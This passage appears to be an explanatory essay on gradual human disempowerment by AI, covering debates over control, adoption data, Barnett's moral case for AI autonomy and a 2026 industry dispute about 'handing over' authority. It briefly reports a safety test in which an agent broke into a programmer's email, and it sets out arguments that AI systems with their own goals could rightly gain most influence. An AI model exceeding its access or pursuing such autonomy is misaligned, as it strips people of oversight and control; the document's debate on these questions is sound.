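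Gradual disempowerment is supposed to take years or decades, so slow adoption alone is not an argument against it. Slow adoption gives people time to write rules and train supervisors, but also to forget how to do the work. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument conflicts with that of Kulveit and colleagues because it claims that people will stay in control throughout.

They have two arguments for it. The first is that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, in permissions, laws and the organisations that use it, so the system cannot remove them by becoming cleverer. The guide therefore says that controlling imperfectly aligned AI is possible and doesn't "seem particularly hard". The second, from an interview that Kling quotes in *AI Links, 7/18/2026* (2026), is that AI will do every task that people can specify precisely, while people keep the rest, including working out what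 to do next. Narayanan thinks people are very unlikely to hand those remaining tasks to AI because nobody can foresee everything that might go wrong. If he is right, people will keep choosing goals, which is most of what agency requires.

### How their expectations have held up

By late 2026, the evidence on adoption mostly supported their view. According to AI Unpacker's *10 AI Predictions for 2026*, Stanford's 2026 AI Index reports that 88 per cent of organisations use AI in at least one area of their work, but that the use of agents is still below 10 per cent in nearly every area. Agents' success rate on a test of ordinary computer tasks rose from about 12 to 66 per cent, so their ability has grown much faster than their use. These figures predate the newest agents, and software companies have moved faster than most, as the firm that doubled its developers' output shows.

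The economy also looked fairly normal. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agrees with them that AI will affect jobs slowly. Thompson notes that economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5 per cent, and pay and employment were rising even in jobs that seemed easy to automate.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's view of what agents can do is harder to assess. Their paper *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) reports that expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers produced by leading agents. They see a growing gap between agents' performance on tasks whose answers a computer can check and on open-ended tasks. The autumn's mathematical proofs are checkable, so they don't contradict this view. But the gap offers only limited protection, because a great deal of work in banks,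 tax offices and engineering firms is also fairly easy to check.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion has held up less well. They expected that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, but in the 2026 persuasion experiments, AI outdid both champion debaters and professional fundraisers. However, giving away part of a £1 bonus is only mildly against one's interests. The AI's lead over the debaters came largely from writing more and faster, but chatbots have that advantage in everyday use too.

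Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence about control also looks too strong. In the British safety test where an agent broke into a programmer's email, ordinary obstacles did not stop the agent, though better permissions might have. But permissions wouldn't help the loan officer who approves a hundred answers at once, because her software never exceeds its authority. Supervising AI keeps people in control only if they have the time and skill to disagree with it. Narayanan and Kapoor forecast that supervision will become a larger part of people's jobs, but that doesn't settle whether people will have that time and skill.

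They have revised their position somewhat. In the guide, they acknowledged that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI learned to improve itself. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says that the framework holds "unless and until" that happens, and he warns AI researchers that handing their own work to machines without setting limits would provoke an even stronger political backlash. By November, Kapoor and colleagues were describing institutions as a source of stability, but one that needs serious reform.

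That is a significant qualification, because the slow institutions that reassure them are also a source of danger. The guide mentions air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. The habits that delay a government's use of new technology can also delay new safeguards. In their reply to Thompson, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the American government is not very good at normal policymaking. If companies adopt AI in five years and legislatures need fifteen to respond, slow institutions will protect people less than the theory suggests. When asked on the Capitalisn't episode *What Everyone's Getting Wrong About AI with Arvind Narayanan* whether a race with China might overcome the usual limits on how fast technology spreads, Narayanan called it "absolutely something to worry about".

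### Is the loss new?

Another objection is that most people never had the control that AI supposedly threatens. If 60 per cent of a country's citizens wanted a company to switch off one of its AI models, they would first have to win an election, pass a law and probably fight the company in court. Wealthy owners already have far more influence than other people, and a large company can ignore a law if the fine is small enough. On this view, AI continues an old concentration of power and needs no separate name.

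Research on American politics gives the objection some support. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) studied nearly 1,800 proposed policy changes and found that, after controlling for the preferences of rich Americans and organised interest groups, the views of average citizens had almost no effect on whether a change was adopted. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) reanalysed the same data and found that rich and middle-income Americans agreed on about 90 per cent of the proposals. When they disagreed, the rich got their way 53 per cent of the time and the middle 47 per cent. Majorities are therefore weaker than civics textbooks suggest, but far from powerless. Some of the obstacles they face also exist for good reasons. For example, the power that lets courts stop a majority from closing a company also lets them protect newspapers.

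The objection is strongest against the view that every use of AI by the powerful is a new kind of risk. A landlord who uses software to raise rents across a city is doing what landlords have long done by telephone, and competition law can deal with it. The risk would be distinct only if AI changed at least two things about power.

First, powerful people would have to stop needing everyone else, which is the danger Duvenaud describes. A mine owner in 1900 could not ignore a strike, and such dependence helped end many earlier concentrations of power. Without that dependence, a small group might hold power far longer than any before it. This would be worse than the earlier cases, but the people at the top would still be in control.

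For humanity as a whole to be gradually disempowered, those people must lose control too. The mine owner's great-granddaughter would have to reach a point where she could not judge her AI's decisions, or could not overrule them without losing her company to a competitor. This would differ from earlier concentrations of power, in which some people always gained what others lost. Greenblatt's argument that owners would defend their own power is therefore a reason to expect power to concentrate in their hands without their losing it to AI.

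In 2026, most people in power still depend on other people's work. Studios need writers, for example, and armies need soldiers. A researcher who wanted early warning that this dependence was ending could look for strikes that no longer hurt employers. To test whether company directors were losing the ability to overrule their AI, she could ask them to overturn one of its major recommendations and see whether they could explain why, carry out their decision and keep the company in business.

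## Is handing control to AI always a loss?

Directors who could no longer overrule their AI would have lost control of their company, but this alone would not show that anyone was worse off. It helps to ask separately whether people are better off, whether they chose the arrangement, and whether they can still change it. Self-driving cars show how the answers can differ. Suppose that software drives more safely than most people do:

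| Arrangement (all invented) | Are people better off? | Did they choose it? | Can they still change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A commuter buys a self-driving car that also has a steering wheel | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An exceptionally careful driver buys the same car, which drives worse than she did | No | Yes | Yes |
| A government bans human driving without consulting anyone, but voters can remove it | Yes | No | Yes |
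| Everyone buys self-driving cars, and 30 years later no car has a steering wheel and nobody can drive | Yes | Each purchase, but not the overall result | Only slowly and at great cost |

People who can't drive could still control how self-driving cars behave on their roads. If a town council can order the cars to slow down near schools, its residents have given up steering but kept a more important decision. They would lose that decision too if only the supplier could change the software and it refused.

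The ability to change an arrangement matters most when nobody is sure how it will turn out, because people can correct it if it goes badly. But keeping that ability has drawbacks. For example, a country that wants to keep human driving as an option has to keep training drivers, and some of them will drive drunk.

### The case for handing over control

Choosing who decides is one way of exercising agency. A patient under general anaesthetic can't decide anything for a few hours, but she chose the operation, and it may let her do more with the rest of her life. Delegation can also give people options they never had. A blind man with a self-driving car can take a job in the next town without asking anyone for a lift.

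Refusing reliable help can also lead to deaths. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year worldwide. If Harari is right that self-driving cars could prevent perhaps 90 per cent of accidents, and deaths fell in proportion, each year of delay in replacing human drivers everywhere would mean more than a million avoidable deaths.

In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, Davidson applies similar reasoning to government. He describes humans as selfish, close-minded and incompetent, and thinks well-aligned AI could be much better in all these respects. He therefore argues that refusing to hand control to it could be "a grave mistake". He adds that people may come to see human decision-making as a security risk, and finds this reasonable, just as nobody would let a ten-year-old make big decisions.

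Governing is only partly like driving. Nearly everyone wants fewer crashes, so a few years of statistics can show whether software drives better than people. A government also has to decide how much to spend on pensions and how much on schools, and statistics can't show what voters ought to prefer. And while ten-year-olds grow up and take over from their parents, people under permanent AI government would never take over from the AI.

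### Barnett's moral argument

Davidson is defending AI that serves people. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett goes further and argues that it could be good for AI systems with their own goals to gain most of the world's influence. He raised this with Kulveit on 30 January 2025, less than five hours after Kulveit had posted *Gradual Disempowerment* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. Earlier that month he had given the argument in full in *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* (Barnett, 2025). It has four steps:

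1. Human influence could shrink peacefully. People would have a much smaller share of wealth, prestige and authority, but AI systems would not attack them, strip them of all their rights or leave them destitute.
2. This need not make individuals worse off, because AI would create new wealth. Many aristocrats prospered during the Industrial Revolution while their class lost its dominance.
3. Advanced AI systems may matter morally for their own sake. What counts is the kind of mind they have, whether it runs on cells or chips.
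4. An impartial judge would therefore count what AI systems gain as well as what people lose, and might conclude that the change was good.

Barnett compares AI systems to children, whom adults allow to grow up, gain legal freedoms and perhaps become powerful. He also imagines parents who have a child genetically engineered to serve them. If she develops a harmless wish of her own, such as to collect paperclips, they brainwash her. Most people would find this horrifying, and Barnett thinks they should ask why they accept much the same plan for AI.

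Barnett leans towards preference utilitarianism, a view on which the right action is the one that best satisfies everyone's preferences. On this view, AI systems would matter morally if they had meaningful preferences, even if they didn't feel pleasure and pain as people do. He would extend their freedoms gradually, because nobody knows how such minds will behave, and restrict any that prove dangerous. He also expects that AI systems with a legal way to pursue their goals would have less reason to rebel.

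This is mainly an argument about welfare. A change can be peaceful even if people didn't choose it, since they could lose their influence through millions of lawful purchases without ever voting on the result. Barnett's definition of a peaceful change also doesn't require that people be able to regain their influence later.

### Replies that depend on what AI is like

Another forum user, Ian Turner, asked how laws could bind superintelligent AI. Barnett answered that each person is already far weaker than the rest of humanity combined, yet most people don't live in fear, because the law protects them. Turner replied that chimpanzees and dolphins could not have created a legal system to keep humans out of their habitats. Barnett's comparison works better if AI systems, like people, need laws to protect them from one another, but those systems could still write laws that don't protect humans.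 This objection would be much weaker if people could verify that AI systems would keep their promises.

Guillaume Corlouer objected that AI systems might be very intelligent without being conscious, in which case their preferences might not matter in themselves and giving them autonomy could turn out very badly. Barnett thinks consciousness may arise easily in minds that perceive and plan, partly because it seems to be widespread among animals. Nobody has a theory of consciousness good enough to settle this. More reliable AI would not settle it either, since a machine could keep its promises without being conscious.

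Another difficulty is that companies shape their AI systems' preferences. One commenter on Barnett's essay suggested that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of the time, would sign away any legal rights it had if the company asked for them back. Granting AI systems autonomy might then just give more power to the companies that train them.

### Replies that would apply even to reliable AI

Duvenaud told Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that existing people should decide the future instead of leaving it to competition. If people keep control and come to think that an AI civilisation would be wonderful, they can create one. A good outcome from competition would be luck, because competition favours whatever grows fastest. Competition could determine the future even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, since no owner would have asked for the combined result.

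Wiblin suggested that human control might be worse if AI systems turn out to have well-being and people exploit them forever. Duvenaud answered that an AI civilisation could also create lesser AI systems and mistreat them, much as human societies have kept slaves. That possibility makes a handover less attractive, but it is no reason to think people would treat AI systems any better.

Wiblin also pointed out that if some things are good regardless of what anyone thinks, locking in today's values could be a mistake, just as it would have been a mistake to stop revising science in the year 1000. Duvenaud replied that AI successors would by default care about growth, not morality. This reply, unlike his argument about who should decide, depends on a prediction about what AI will value.

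Duvenaud thinks a good outcome would probably be "mostly handed off" to AI, provided that people would approve of how it was running things if it asked them. He and Barnett therefore disagree less about whether AI should end up making most decisions than about how the world should get there.

Duvenaud's estimate of the chance of doom by 2100 depends heavily on what he considers valuable. He told Wiblin that it would fall from 70–80 per cent to 5–10 per cent if he thought flourishing competition was good in itself. Someone who shared his forecast and Barnett's values could be fairly optimistic.

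Others hold that self-government has value even when an expert would choose better. Heidari and Mohseni make this point about research priorities, using a comparison with an election. They accept that deliberating about everything would be too burdensome. People can delegate many routine choices, as long as they set the standards for judging AI's proposals and keep real authority to reject them.

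Another reason comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that illegitimate power over someone counts as domination even if nobody ever uses it. On this account, which Bales discusses without taking a side, a slave is dominated even by a kind master. If people could not remove a benevolent AI government or hold it accountable, they might be in a similar position however well it treated them.

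Self-government can't outweigh everything. Few people would accept a million road deaths a year to keep the right to drive. Self-government matters much more when a society is choosing its aims, because people may value making that choice themselves, and because they have no agreed way to tell whether an expert chose correctly.

### The dispute of November 2026

By late 2026, people at the leading AI companies were arguing about these questions in public. In October, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, criticised what he called a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will replace people as the driving force behind society. He said people in the industry share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026).

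On 25 November, Axios published *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026). Citing unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, Mills reported a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an unnamed employee of a big AI lab who expected AI to rule permanently. He said this was not the outcome he wanted most, but he preferred it to everyone dying. These accounts suggest that some insiders hold such views, but they don't establish how many.

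An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often argued for human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Mills also quotes earlier remarks by Amodei. In February he said that people would really want to hand "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. In a 2024 essay he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. But he has said that people will want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they make worse decisions.

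Amodei responded on X the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI, and said that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", according to the Newsweek article *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). He said the Axios report had blurred the difference between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish. He wrote that more autonomy for AI in such work is "clearly desirable in many cases and will save a lot of lives", as quoted in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026). A spokesperson told Newsweek that Axios stood by its report.

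Two rival executives had already supported human control, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote on X, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people "to have the agency over the future" and called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Castro notes that this is close to Amodei's stated position. According to Constantin (2026) in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products, and Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, agreed. All of these executives work for competing companies, so each has a commercial reason to present their own company's approach as the responsible one.

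Amodei's distinction works well for cars, because a government can let software do the driving and still write the traffic laws. It works less well for an economy in which AI decides whom to reward, because that is close to governing. He described such an economy only as one possibility. Delegated tasks can also add up. A ministry that has AI draft one rule after another may end up with laws that nobody there could have written or can properly check. Amodei accepts that one kind of task needs limits, which is AI building more powerful AI without adequate human supervision. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the company's code in September. It also notes that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks.

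Some critics were not convinced by the denial. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that readers can reasonably infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks that most AI companies know a handover is a bad solution but have nothing better to offer. The only better alternative he knows of is not to build superintelligent AI. That would mean giving up any cures that only such AI could find, but not necessarily safer roads, since a car could drive better than a person without superintelligence.
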